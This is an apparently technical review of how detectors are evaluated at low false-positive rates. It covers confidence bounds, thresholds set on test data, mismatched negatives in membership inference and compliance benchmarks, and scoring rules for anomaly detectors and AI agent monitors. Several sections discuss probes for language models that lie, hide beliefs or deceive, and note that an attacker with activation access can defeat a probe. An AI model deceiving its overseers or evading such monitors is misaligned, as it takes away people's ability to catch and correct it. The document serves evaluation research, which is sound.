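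By default, the function also drops points that lie on a straight line between their neighbours. This does not change the shape of the curve, but when scores are tied it can remove the point required for a strict reading. If a detector reaches (0.5%, 10%), (1%, 20%) and (1.5%, 30%), the function can drop the middle point, and a strict reading at 1% is then 10% instead of 20%. Setting *drop_intermediate* to false prevents this.

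Other software, such as Lightning AI's *Sensitivity At Specificity* function, applies the strict rule and returns the highest sensitivity available at or above a minimum specificity. With that minimum set to 99%, the yes/no judge scores zero.

### How many negatives a 1% cap needs

A measured FPR is an estimate from a sample, and small samples leave a lot of room for error. If a detector's true FPR is f, the chance that it raises no false alarm on n independent negatives is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest f for which this chance is still 5% is the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR:

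f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 negatives, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true FPR is 2.95%, almost three times the usual 1% cap. A common shortcut for approximating this bound is to divide 3 by the number of negatives.

To claim with 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%, an evaluator needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, or 299 negatives with no false alarms. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) derives the same formula for the minimum sample needed to set a threshold with such a guarantee. For a 5% cap, the minimum is 59. One false alarm raises the requirement for a 1% cap to 473 negatives.

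The table gives upper bounds for several results, assuming that the evaluator fixed the threshold beforehand.

| Negatives | False alarms | Measured FPR | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 0% | 13.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 2.95% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 10.2% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 900 | 9 | 1% | 1.7% |

The top row matches Claude Opus 4.8's result on VendorBench-100, where it flagged none of the 21 real photographs. Its true FPR could still be about one in eight. The yes/no judge raised five false alarms in 100, so its true FPR could be just over 10%.

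These bounds assume that the negatives are independent and come from the same population as the items the detector will be used on. Three hundred passages from ten authors are not 300 independent negatives, because a detector that errs on one author's style may flag all thirty of that author's passages.

### Thresholds chosen on the test negatives

Many evaluations choose the threshold on the same negatives they use to report the FPR. The measured FPR then meets the cap by construction, so it cannot reveal an error in the threshold. If the sample happens to contain few high-scoring negatives, the threshold falls and the TPR rises, while the measured FPR stays at 1%.

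The average error is easy to calculate when scores have no ties. The scores of n negatives divide the scale into n + 1 gaps, counting those below the lowest score and above the highest. Before anyone sees the scores, a new negative is equally likely to land in any gap. If the evaluator sets the threshold as low as possible while allowing m false alarms, m + 1 gaps lie above it. The expected true FPR is therefore (m + 1) / (n + 1).

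If a threshold is set to allow nine false alarms in a sample of 900 negatives, its expected false-positive rate (FPR) on new negatives is 10/901, or 1.11%. If it is set to allow one in 100, the expected FPR is 2/101, or 1.98%, nearly twice the 1% cap. The chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% is about 59% with the larger sample and 74% with the smaller one.

Tong and colleagues demonstrated the problem by simulating 1,000 datasets, each with 1,000 items split about evenly between positives and negatives. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured FPR at or below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which here averaged the FPR over five subsets of the negatives, did no better.

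Their solution is to choose a stricter threshold using negatives held out from the detector's training. If m of the n held-out negatives score above the threshold, the chance that its true FPR exceeds α is at most the probability of m or fewer false alarms when each negative has a probability α of causing one. The evaluator picks the largest m for which this probability is acceptably small.

To guarantee a 1% false-positive cap with 95% confidence, a threshold set on 900 negatives may leave at most three of them above it, instead of nine. The stricter threshold also catches fewer positives, so a TPR measured with nine false alarms allowed is higher than this guarantee can support. With several thousand negatives, the two thresholds are much closer.

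### Percentiles over tokens instead of responses

A percentile can also be computed over the wrong unit. Cooney and colleagues found an example when they replicated a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The probe uses a model's internal activations to score each token (a word or piece of a word), and a response's score is the mean of its token scores. The original study reported a TPR of at least 96% at a 1% FPR.

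To cap false positives at 1% of harmless responses, the evaluator should set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those responses' mean scores. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the harmless responses, took the 99th percentile of their scores, and applied that threshold to response means. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published performance only by copying this step. When they corrected it, the TPR at a 1% FPR on a role-playing dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

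The drop is surprising in both size and direction. Individual token scores usually vary more than averages over many tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores should normally be higher than that of the response means. The pooled threshold would then have been too strict, and correcting it would have raised the TPR. Because the TPR fell, the pooled threshold must have been too low, and more than 1% of the harmless responses must have exceeded it.

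Cooney and colleagues do not explain the direction. They note that the original study had already found its thresholds unstable, with small changes such as reading a different layer of the model causing large changes in TPR. One possible explanation is that the harmless responses differed in length, but this is conjecture. Suppose 980 of them have 200 tokens each and low scores, while 20 have five tokens each and high scores. The short responses make up 2% of the responses, so they determine the 99th percentile of the response means. But they contain only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, or 0.05%, so they have almost no effect on the pooled percentile. Comparing the lengths and scores of the calibration responses would test this idea.

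The corrected TPR is still far above the no-skill value of 1%, but the probe misses 26.8% of deceptive responses instead of 4%. That is a large difference for anyone who relies on the probe to catch a deceptive model.

Other results from the same study show how much a badly placed threshold can hurt performance even when the units match. On models trained to lie, the replicated probe and a newer one both had an AUROC of 0.75. With thresholds set on unrelated chat data, their balanced accuracy (the average of TPR and TNR) was 0.52 and 0.65 respectively. Always-flag and never-flag both score 0.50, so the replicated probe barely beat a trivial baseline at its chosen threshold, although its scores still contained useful information.

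## Positives and negatives that differ in something else

A false-positive rate applies only to the negatives used to measure it. If those negatives differ from the positives in topic, date, source or style, a detector can respond to that difference alone and still catch most of the positives with a false-positive rate below 1%. The flaw in such a test is the choice of negatives, not the threshold or the counting.

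### A topic detector under a 1% cap

Suppose a researcher tests a lie detector on an AI assistant that gives financial advice. The assistant lies in 100 conversations and answers honestly in another 100. The researcher sets the threshold on 1,000 ordinary chats so that the detector flags 1% of them. In fact the detector only measures whether a conversation is about finance.

| Items | Number | Flagged | Rate |
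|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chats, used to set the cap | 1,000 | 10 | FPR 1% |
| Lies in the finance scenario | 100 | 100 | TPR 100% |
| Honest answers in the finance scenario | 100 | 100 | FPR 100% |

The researcher could correctly report a TPR of 100% at a 1% FPR, and an AUC of about 0.995 for lies against ordinary chats. But the detector also flags every honest answer in the finance scenario, so there it behaves exactly like the always-flag baseline. Adding more ordinary chats would only give a more precise estimate of the FPR on ordinary chats, which doesn't matter here.

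For any detector that reads only the text, TPR minus FPR cannot exceed the total variation distance between positives and negatives. This distance is the largest gap between the share of positives and the share of negatives that fit any single description. All of the lies but only 1% of the ordinary chats are about finance, so the distance is at least 99 percentage points. If both groups come from the same distribution, the distance is zero and no text-only detector can do better than random flagging.

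Matched negatives differ from the positives in almost nothing except the property. In the example, they are the honest answers in the finance scenario. The pairs of vulnerable and patched functions described earlier are matched in the same way. For models trained to hide a goal, *Telling FIBS* scores each model's lies against its honest answers from the same experimental condition.

Real deception probes also respond to surface cues. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ran two published probes on honest text that kept features of deceptive-looking settings, and often found high false-positive rates. Cues such as high-stakes vocabulary, villainous characters, role-play and negative sentiment can mislead a probe.

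### Membership inference without the model

The best-documented case comes from membership inference, which researchers use to study privacy, look for copyrighted material in training data and check whether a model has "unlearned" data.

With a small model, an evaluator can train on a random part of a dataset and use the rest as non-members. Large models rarely come with such a held-out set, so evaluators have often collected non-members afterwards and tried to make them resemble the training data. Das and colleagues examined eight test sets for large models, most of them built this way, and tried three blind methods that never query a model:

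- Date detection extracts the dates in a text and guesses "member" if they all fall before a cutoff.
- A bag-of-words classifier learns which words are more common in members, ignoring their order. It trains on 80% of the items and predicts the rest.
- Greedy selection looks for rare strings. It ranks short sequences of words or characters by the share of members that contain them divided by the share of non-members that do, takes the best, and repeats. It then guesses "member" for any new item that contains one of the chosen strings.

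On every test set, at least one of these methods scored higher than the best published attack that used the model.

| Test set | Members | Non-members | Metric | Best attack | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 | Pages from after the start of 2023 | TPR at 5% FPR | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 88.0% | 91.4% |
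| Temporal Wiki | Wikipedia text from before March 2020 | Articles from after August 2023 | AUC | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Temporal arXiv | Papers from before July 2020 | Papers from August 2020 | AUC | 74.5% | 75.3% |
| arXiv, all against one month | All papers in the training set | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month each | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 2.7% |
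| LAION-MI | Images with English captions | Images with captions translated into English | TPR at 1% FPR | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Gutenberg | Books added to the site before February 2019 | Books added later | TPR at 1% FPR | 18.8% | 55.1% |

On WikiMIA, using dates alone gave a true positive rate of 52.3% at a 5% false positive rate, higher than the best attack. On the fifth test set, the blind method labeled any paper citing only work from before 2022 as a member. This identified 10.6% of members with no false positives.

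The creators of several of the test sets had tried to remove such differences. Both groups in the Gutenberg set, for example, contain only books published between 1850 and 1910. But Project Gutenberg had changed the header it adds to each book. For instance, a link in the header once ended in ".htm" and later in ".html". Greedy selection found such traces in the first 1,000 characters. Even on the books' text alone, it reached a TPR of 16.6% at a 1% FPR.

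LAION-MI's builders chose member and non-member captions that a classifier found hard to tell apart on average. But the non-member captions came from translation software that never output certain characters. The non-breaking space, for example, appeared in 0.30% of member captions and in no non-member captions. Such outliers hardly affect an average score, but they matter a great deal when the false-alarm rate is capped at 1%, because a detector can flag every caption containing one without using up any of the allowed false alarms.

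Three of the eight margins over the best attack are smaller than one percentage point, and the trained blind methods learned from labelled members and non-members, which many attacks do not use. The test sets are still flawed, because a blind method should do no better than chance on them. An AUC of 79.9% without querying the target model is evidence of that flaw whether the best attack scores 79.6% or 85%. The attacks may still have extracted some information from the models, but these test sets cannot separate it from differences in the text.

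### Test sets built to defeat blind baselines

Researchers still use flawed test sets, partly because they have few alternatives. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports results on WikiMIA and on a successor that only moves the date boundary. It acknowledges the problem but notes that few other tests work for OpenAI's closed models. *FiMMIA* (2025) ran model-free classifiers on several recent text and image test sets and found severe differences between members and non-members in most of them.

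Das and colleagues recommended models whose developers had split the data at random, such as those trained on the Pile, a public collection of text with an official test split. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how removing duplicates can spoil even a random split. Suppose the developers remove duplicates within the training set, and an evaluator later removes test documents that overlap with it. Two near-identical rare documents will both remain if they fall in the test set, but only one will remain if they fall in the training set. The two sets then differ in how often they contain near-duplicates, and on some such splits a bag-of-words classifier has reached an AUC of 0.86.

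Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the training data itself. The developers of the Pythia language models shuffled their data, published the order and saved copies of each model during training. Wang and colleagues took the copy saved at step 97,000. They count examples the model had processed by then as members and later examples as non-members, so an example's group depends only on the shuffle.

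Four kinds of blind classifier scored AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. Six published attacks did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513 and a standard error of about 0.013 on five models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The highest TPR at a 1% FPR was 2.5%. If each test used 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, as the standard errors suggest, an attack with no information would do at least that well about once in 120 tests. The study ran 30 tests, so its best result could be due to chance. These findings apply to the six attacks, not to membership inference in general. Wang and colleagues cite a stronger method that succeeds on large language models, but it requires training many reference models and was too expensive for them to test.

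In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members to non-members instead of using a random split, which let them cover nine kinds of data from three stages of training. For each kind, they searched the training data for members whose word frequencies and average length matched those of the non-members. They also matched dates and text-quality scores where these were available. A blind bag-of-words classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and its AUCs for individual kinds of data ranged from 0.48 to 0.52.

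The best attacks reached an AUC of 0.68 on this benchmark, so some information about membership seems to leak. Curated mathematics problems were the easiest to detect. One of the two best attacks, which compares the model's error on a text with how far ordinary compression software can shrink it, averaged 0.59 on pre-training data and 0.78 on data from the middle stage. When Shi and colleagues deliberately used mismatched members, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the 0.18 by which the best attacks beat chance.

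The blind baseline of 0.50 is weaker evidence here than it is for a random split. Shi and colleagues selected members to match on word frequencies, and a bag-of-words classifier uses only word frequencies, so the baseline mostly tests the feature they had already balanced. LAION-MI is an example of how outliers can remain after two sets are matched on average. A stricter test would use a blind classifier that takes word order into account and report its true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate.

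Other researchers now test whole datasets instead of single items. *Excess Separability* (2026) does this to detect whether benchmark questions leaked into training data. A signal too weak to classify one text can become clear when combined over thousands. Any difference in style between the two sets adds up in the same way, so these tests still need a blind baseline.

### A blind model as the control

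*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues, October 2026) includes the control in its audit, which tests whether a particular table was in a model's training data. Tabular foundation models learn from many tables and then predict missing values in new ones. The audit queries the model with altered versions of the table, turns the answers into several hundred measurements, and trains a classifier to distinguish tables that were in the training data from tables that weren't.

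The tables that a model trained on may differ from the available non-members in ways other than membership. Wahdany and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with the same tables and membership labels on a "blind" model, TabPFN-2.5, which trained on none of the member tables. If the classifier still predicts the labels from the blind model's answers, it must be using differences between the tables. The results table shows AUCs for an auditor who already knows some members.

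| Audited model | Audited model's answers | Blind model's answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAP-RPT-1-OSS | 0.994 | 0.689 | +0.306 |
| TabDPT | 0.695 | 0.611 | +0.084 |
| nanoTabPFN | 0.539 | 0.497 | +0.042 |
| Real-TabPFN-2.5 | 0.542 | 0.560 | −0.018 |

SAP-RPT-1-OSS clearly leaks its training tables, although its score of 0.994 should be compared with the blind model's score, not with chance. TabDPT's AUC of 0.695 would look like moderate leakage without this control, but the blind model accounts for more than half of its margin over chance. With a different classifier, the difference between TabDPT and the blind model disappears (0.675 against 0.686). Real-TabPFN-2.5 shows no leakage by this method.

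The difference between the audited model's score and the blind model's can overstate leakage, because the blind model may also be worse at bringing out ordinary differences between tables. One result counts against that explanation for SAP-RPT-1-OSS, since the measurements that mattered most for it contributed little when the classifier used the blind model's answers. In a harder version of the audit, where the auditor knows only non-members, SAP-RPT-1-OSS scored 0.652 and the blind model 0.442. The difference of 0.210 is larger than the audited model's lead over chance, which is 0.152. Wahdany and colleagues publish both scores, so readers can make either comparison.

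### Compliance detectors that do not need the rule

Labels can also leak into a test through the way people or models write the examples. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audits detectors that check whether a case breaks a written rule, such as a limit on how long a company may keep personal data. Each case in the paper's main dataset, OmniCompliance, has a rule, a scenario and an outcome. The outcome states the verdict, for example that a regulator fined the company, so trivial text baselines score close to the maximum.

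Deleting the outcome did little to fix the problem. The mean AUROC of the researchers' own probe fell only from 0.968 to 0.952 over 20 areas of regulation, because the verdict could still be inferred from the scenarios. When a writer knows the label before writing the text, or someone can recover it from the text afterwards, the wording tends to reveal the label.

With the outcomes removed, a classifier using weighted word counts still scored 0.896, and a sentiment measure the researchers had fitted to film reviews scored 0.914. The best trivial baseline in each area scored 0.925 on average. The researchers had decided before the experiments that their probe should clearly beat that baseline in at least 12 of the 20 areas, but it did so in 11. They also found that a word-count model could largely solve four of seven public compliance benchmarks without using the rule.

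In their next test, deleting the rule changed the probe's AUROC from 0.952 to 0.955, and replacing the rule with one from another area of regulation also gave 0.955. Deleting the scenario instead cut the AUROC to 0.563. The probe was detecting scenarios that sound like violations, without relying on the rule.

To remove that shortcut, Sadhu and colleagues crossed two rules with two scenarios. The following illustration uses a company that keeps personal data for either 400 or 30 days:

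| | Kept for 400 days | Kept for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Rule: delete within 90 days | Violation | Compliant |
| Rule: keep for at least 90 days | Compliant | Violation |

Each rule and each scenario appears once in a violation and once in a compliant case, so neither predicts the label on its own. Adding separate scores for the two, as a linear word-count model does, doesn't predict it either. Suppose a detector gives the two rules scores of a and b, and the two scenarios scores of c and d. The violations then score a + c and b + d, while the compliant cases score a + d and b + c. Both pairs have the same total, so if one violation ranks above both compliant cases, the other must rank below both, which gives an AUROC of 0.5.

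On 200 of these groups, word counts scored exactly 0.500, and most of the fast detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.54. The best probe retrained on the crossed data reached 0.670. A language model that reasoned step by step reached 0.849 on a sample of 40 groups and judged all four cases correctly in 74.4% of its groups, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. The sample is small, but it is enough to rule out an impossible test as the reason the fast detectors failed.

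### Lie detectors away from ordinary chat

Lie detection resembles the finance example, because researchers often set a detector's threshold on ordinary conversations and then apply it to other data. Cooney and colleagues did this with three detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The first is the Apollo probe. Its original threshold code had the percentile error described earlier, but this test uses the corrected version. The second, the Did-You-Lie probe, reads a model's activations while the model answers whether it has just lied. The third compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in answers to 50 unrelated questions.

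Cooney and colleagues first tested models prompted to lie, then models they had trained to lie about a hidden behaviour or belief. One of the trained models, for example, assumes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. The honest answers come from similar questions about things the model has no reason to hide, such as the user's age or hair colour. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
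|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

TPR minus FPR equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For Apollo, this difference fell from 70 percentage points to 4, so Apollo flagged lies and honest answers at almost the same rate, although its threshold still met the 1% cap on Alpaca.

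The detectors also became worse at ranking lies above honest answers, so the threshold explains only part of the drop. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, but Apollo fell far short. By this rough estimate, about half of Apollo's drop in balanced accuracy came from a weaker signal and half from a threshold that did not transfer.

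Apollo also fails when a prompt, rather than training, makes a model hide the user's gender. Its balanced accuracy there was 0.50, so the change of scenario was enough to make it fail. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the same test, which suggests that training caused its drop on the trained models. A language model that read the subject model's written reasoning did best on the trained models, at 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which that reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favoured this method.

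A probe can also learn the instruction instead of the lie. Many deception probes learn from pairs in which one prompt asks for honesty and the other for deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) calculates how well a perfect detector of the instruction would agree with the label "the model lied". With equal numbers of both instructions, the agreement is

½ × [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of answers in which the model lies under that instruction. If the model always obeys, the agreement is 100%, and no score on this data can distinguish an instruction detector from a lie detector. If it lies 5% of the time under the honest instruction and 60% under the deceptive one, the agreement is 77.5%. The instruction detector would then catch 92% of lies while flagging 30% of truthful answers. In a control experiment, probes could still tell the two instructions apart from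 inserted responses that made no claim, so there was no lie to detect.

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report that a probe trained on generic honest and deceptive instructions had an average AUC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets, and only 0.374 on one of them. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms and that each needs its own probe. But probes would also score this well if the honest and deceptive answers within a dataset differed in some incidental way. Training a text-only classifier on the same splits would help decide between these explanations.

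### Why trustworthy examples of lying are scarce

Matching lies with honest answers requires knowing which are which. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a goal. Labelling a statement as strategic deception requires a claim about what the system believes and wants, and the statement being false is not enough to establish either.

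A model that gives a false answer may not be trying to deceive anyone. If its developers train it to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice, it may have learned that response without any aim of misleading Alice. It may also be role-playing. In one example from MASK, a widely used honesty test, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US president asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach but surrounded the denial with stage directions, as if writing fiction. If a test's deceptive examples are mostly role-play and its honest ones are mostly ordinary help, a detector that only recognizes role-play will score well on it.

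A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. An evaluator who scored that claim as a lie might be mislabelling a sincere error. Researchers often infer a model's beliefs from its answers in a neutral setting and assume that those beliefs carry over to the test, but this example shows that they may not.

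Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems and find each useful but incomplete. Detecting known falsehoods avoids questions about intent, but the evaluator must still establish what the model believes. Labels based on a model's written reasoning are clearer, but they select for lies that the model mentions in that reasoning. A detector could then succeed by detecting talk of deception and miss any lie that the model plans without writing it down.

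Cooney and colleagues used a language model to review a published dataset in which models appear to give wrong answers to avoid helping with dangerous projects. Its judgments conflicted with the dataset's answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The reviewing model also makes mistakes, but if the answer key is wrong in even half of these cases, many of the examples labelled as lies are not lies. Such labelling errors can make a detector look worse than it is, or better if the detector happens to make the same errors.

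### When a correlated cue is still useful

One reply is that a monitor does not have to detect lying itself. If lies cluster in certain situations, a monitor may catch them by flagging those situations. Cooney and colleagues accept a version of this. They distinguish a strong hope that detectors will support confident claims about what a model believes from a weak hope that detectors will be one auditing tool among several, even if they respond to something that only accompanies lying.

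The finance detector illustrates when the reply holds. Suppose a general-purpose assistant has 100,000 conversations, of which 1,000 are about finance. It lies in 80 of the finance conversations and 20 of the others. Flagging every finance conversation catches 80% of the lies at an FPR of 0.9%. 8% of the flags are correct, compared with 0.1% for conversations picked at random, so the detector would greatly help reviewers who can read only 1,000 conversations. If a bank then uses it on an assistant that discusses only finance, the detector flags every conversation and saves the reviewers no work.

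The cue is therefore useful only while it remains associated with lying in the conversations the detector will screen, and the evaluator has to measure the FPR on negatives from those conversations. Sadhu and colleagues found that the general direction of their compliance probe transferred to new kinds of data better than its threshold. With one threshold for all domains, the FPR at which the probe caught 95% of violations rose to between 77% and 94%.

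A cue also loses its value when someone has a reason to avoid it. Sadhu and colleagues used their probe to choose among a model's candidate responses, which raised the share that followed instructions by 5.2 percentage points over random choice. An attacker with access to the model's activations could remove the gain entirely. The researchers recommend the probe for ranking responses when nobody is trying to fool it, but advise against relying on it alone to enforce rules.

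A cue that only correlates with whether a text was in the training data cannot support a claim about the model itself. The date of a Wikipedia page may predict well whether a model trained on it, which is enough for someone who only wants a likely answer. But a date detector gives the same result for a model that never saw the page, so it cannot show that a particular developer used a copyrighted text. Its result also stays the same after a developer tries to make a model forget the page, so it cannot show whether the attempt worked.

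## Credit for partial hits and the best of many tries

Even with a sound threshold and well-matched negatives, noise can score well when one success in many tries is enough. This happens when a single flagged moment counts as detecting a long event, or when researchers run a detector many times and report the best run.

### One flagged point for a whole event

A time-series anomaly detector looks for unusual stretches in measurements taken over time, such as a water plant's sensor readings or a website's traffic. It scores every point and flags those that score above a threshold. Faults usually last a while, so the positives come in unbroken runs called anomalous segments.

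Point adjustment is a scoring rule that counts every point in an anomalous segment as detected if the detector flags at least one of them. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced it for monitoring web services, on the reasoning that one alert during a fault is enough for engineers to act. In an example from *Navigating the Metric Maze* (Sørbø and Ruocco, 2023), a detector makes two short predictions, one of them inside a long anomaly. Its F1 is 0.17 when every point counts separately and 0.95 after adjustment.

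Suppose a detector flags each point at random with probability r. It misses any one point with probability 1 − r, so it misses all L points of a segment with probability (1 − r)ᴸ. The chance that it hits the segment is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ᴸ

If a detector flags each point independently with probability r and every anomalous segment has length L, its expected TPR after adjustment is 1 − (1 − r)ᴸ. Adjustment doesn't change the predictions for normal points, so the expected FPR is still r. With r = 2% and L = 101, the chance of missing a whole segment is 0.98¹⁰¹, or 13%. Random flagging therefore has an expected TPR of 87% at an FPR of 2%, while without adjustment its expected TPR would be 2%. If the FPR is capped at 1%, the expected TPR after adjustment is 64%.

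Gim and Min (2023), in *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay function*, derive the same formula and the resulting precision. The table applies both formulas to a detector that flags 1% of points at random in a long series where 5% of points are anomalous. Its FPR is 1% in every row.

| Segment length | Adjusted TPR | Adjusted precision | Adjusted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 0.017 |
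| 10 | 10% | 33% | 0.149 |
| 100 | 63% | 77% | 0.695 |
| 500 | 99% | 84% | 0.910 |

Random flagging scores even higher on longer segments, and with fewer flags. When a segment is 5,000 points long, flagging 0.1% of points at random gives an F1 of about 0.99.

The cap fails here because the evaluator counts hits per segment and false alarms per point. To use one unit for both, the evaluator could cut the normal stretches into windows of 101 points and count each window that contains a flag as a false alarm. Random flagging at 2% would then hit 87% of both the anomalous segments and the normal windows, so TPR would equal FPR again.

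### Steps and transcripts

Evaluations of AI agent monitors can have the same mismatch. A monitor may score each step of an agent's transcript separately. If any flagged step counts as catching the transcript, a monitor that flags 1% of steps at random catches 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of misbehaving transcripts that are 100 steps long. It also raises a false alarm on 63% of harmless ones. Comparing the 63% detection rate with the 1% per-step flag rate makes random flagging look useful. The AgentDecept result discussed earlier has the same flaw. For transcripts of 500 steps, flagging 1% of steps at random would catch 99%.

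Counting a transcript as caught after one flagged step is reasonable, since one alert may be enough to make a reviewer open it. But one alert can also make a reviewer open a harmless transcript, so false alarms must be counted per transcript too. A random monitor could flag only about one step in 10,000 to keep false alarms at 1% of harmless 100-step transcripts.

Real monitors don't flag steps independently, so an evaluator cannot calculate the per-transcript FPR from the per-step FPR. If a monitor flags 1% of the steps in a set of harmless 100-step transcripts, all the flags could fall in 1% of the transcripts, or every transcript could contain exactly one, so the per-transcript FPR could be anything from 1% to 100%. The evaluator can measure it by giving each transcript the score of its highest-scoring step and setting the threshold on those scores.

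Transcript length can still inflate a random monitor's score. Suppose misbehaving transcripts have 200 steps and harmless ones have 50. If the monitor flags steps at random, just often enough to flag 1% of the harmless transcripts, it catches 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%, of the misbehaving ones. The no-skill value is then almost four times the cap, even though both rates are measured per transcript. Matching the two groups on length removes the difference.

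### Random scores against published detectors

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) compared random scores with seven published detectors on five common datasets. They averaged the random results over five seeds and used the best available figures for the published detectors. For each detector, including the random one, they chose the threshold that maximised its score.

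| Dataset | Random, adjusted F1 | Best published, adjusted F1 | Random, plain F1 | Best published, plain F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT (water treatment) | 0.969 | 0.935 | 0.216 | 0.810 |
| WADI (water distribution) | 0.965 | 0.855 | 0.109 | 0.570 |
| MSL (spacecraft) | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.190 | 0.217 |
| SMAP (spacecraft) | 0.961 | 0.942 | 0.227 | 0.333 |
| SMD (servers) | 0.804 | 0.944 | 0.080 | 0.529 |

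After point adjustment, random scores beat every published detector on four of the five datasets. The exception is SMD, where anomalies are rarer and segments average only 90 points, compared with hundreds or thousands elsewhere.

Random detection has almost the same plain F1 scores as always-flag, the best uninformed detector on F1. On MSL, both score 0.190. The seven published detectors had plain F1 scores between 0.190 and 0.217 on MSL, barely better than always-flag, but their adjusted scores ranged from 0.678 to 0.927.

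Gim and Min report a similar result for a later detector, AnomalyTrans. Its adjusted F1 was between 0.882 and 0.943 on three datasets, but its plain F1 equalled that of random scores to three decimal places on all three. The detector may still be informative, because one prompt alert per fault could be very useful to an engineer and would still give a low F1 when every point counts. But a high adjusted F1 doesn't establish that AnomalyTrans is useful, since random scores also get a high adjusted F1.

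Papers still use point adjustment. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) tries every threshold and reports the highest adjusted F1, along with a stricter version that requires an alert soon after the anomaly starts. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) reports adjusted F1, plain F1 and a measure with less generous adjustment. The October 2026 survey *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* strongly advises against adjusted F1 but finds no universally accepted replacement.

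### The replacement metrics

Researchers have proposed several alternatives that still give some credit for partial or slightly mistimed detections:

- PA%K, which Kim and colleagues introduced, adjusts a segment only if the detector flags more than K% of its points.
- Affiliation, from Huet, Navarro and Rossi (2022), in *Local Evaluation of Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, assigns each moment to the nearest true event. It then scores how close the flags are to that event compared with a point placed at random.
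- Volume under the surface, which *VUS* (2025) describes, adds a tolerance buffer on each side of an event and averages the area under the ROC or precision–recall curve over many buffer widths. The two versions are VUS-ROC and VUS-PR.

PA%K stops sparse random flagging from getting credit for long segments. With K = 20, a 101-point segment must contain 21 flags to count as detected, and random flagging at a rate of 1% puts about one there. But random flagging at a rate somewhat above K% still gets credit for almost every long segment. In Gim and Min's tests on SWaT, random scores got an F1 of 0.453 under both point adjustment and PA%K with K = 20. Flagging about a third of the points at random would produce this result. Capping the false-positive rate well below K% rules out such heavy random flagging.

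Gim and Min object that PA%K undervalues early alerts. In a small example, a detector that flagged an anomaly as soon as it began scored 0.222 under PA%K and 0.933 under point adjustment. They suggest reducing the credit with each step of delay. With a 10% reduction per step, the TPR of a detector that flags 1% of points at random falls from 63% under point adjustment to about 9% on 100-point segments.

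Under the affiliation metrics, always-flag has perfect recall and a precision just above one half when anomalies are rare, so its F1 is about 0.67. Huet and colleagues interpret a precision near 0.5 as no better than random, but readers who see only the F1 could easily mistake 0.67 for moderate success. On SWaT, a detector that flagged almost everything scored 0.69, higher than two of the three real detectors Huet and colleagues tested.

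That nearly-always-flag detector did much better on an older range-based metric, which averages precision over the stretches that a detector flags. Huet and colleagues took one anomaly of 940 points, which they assumed was easy to find, and flagged every other point in it. This created about 470 one-point predictions, all correct. They then flagged everything outside the anomaly, which added two very long predictions that were mostly wrong. The average precision was about 470/472, and the range-based F1 was 0.99. The F1 was 0.21 when every point was counted separately.

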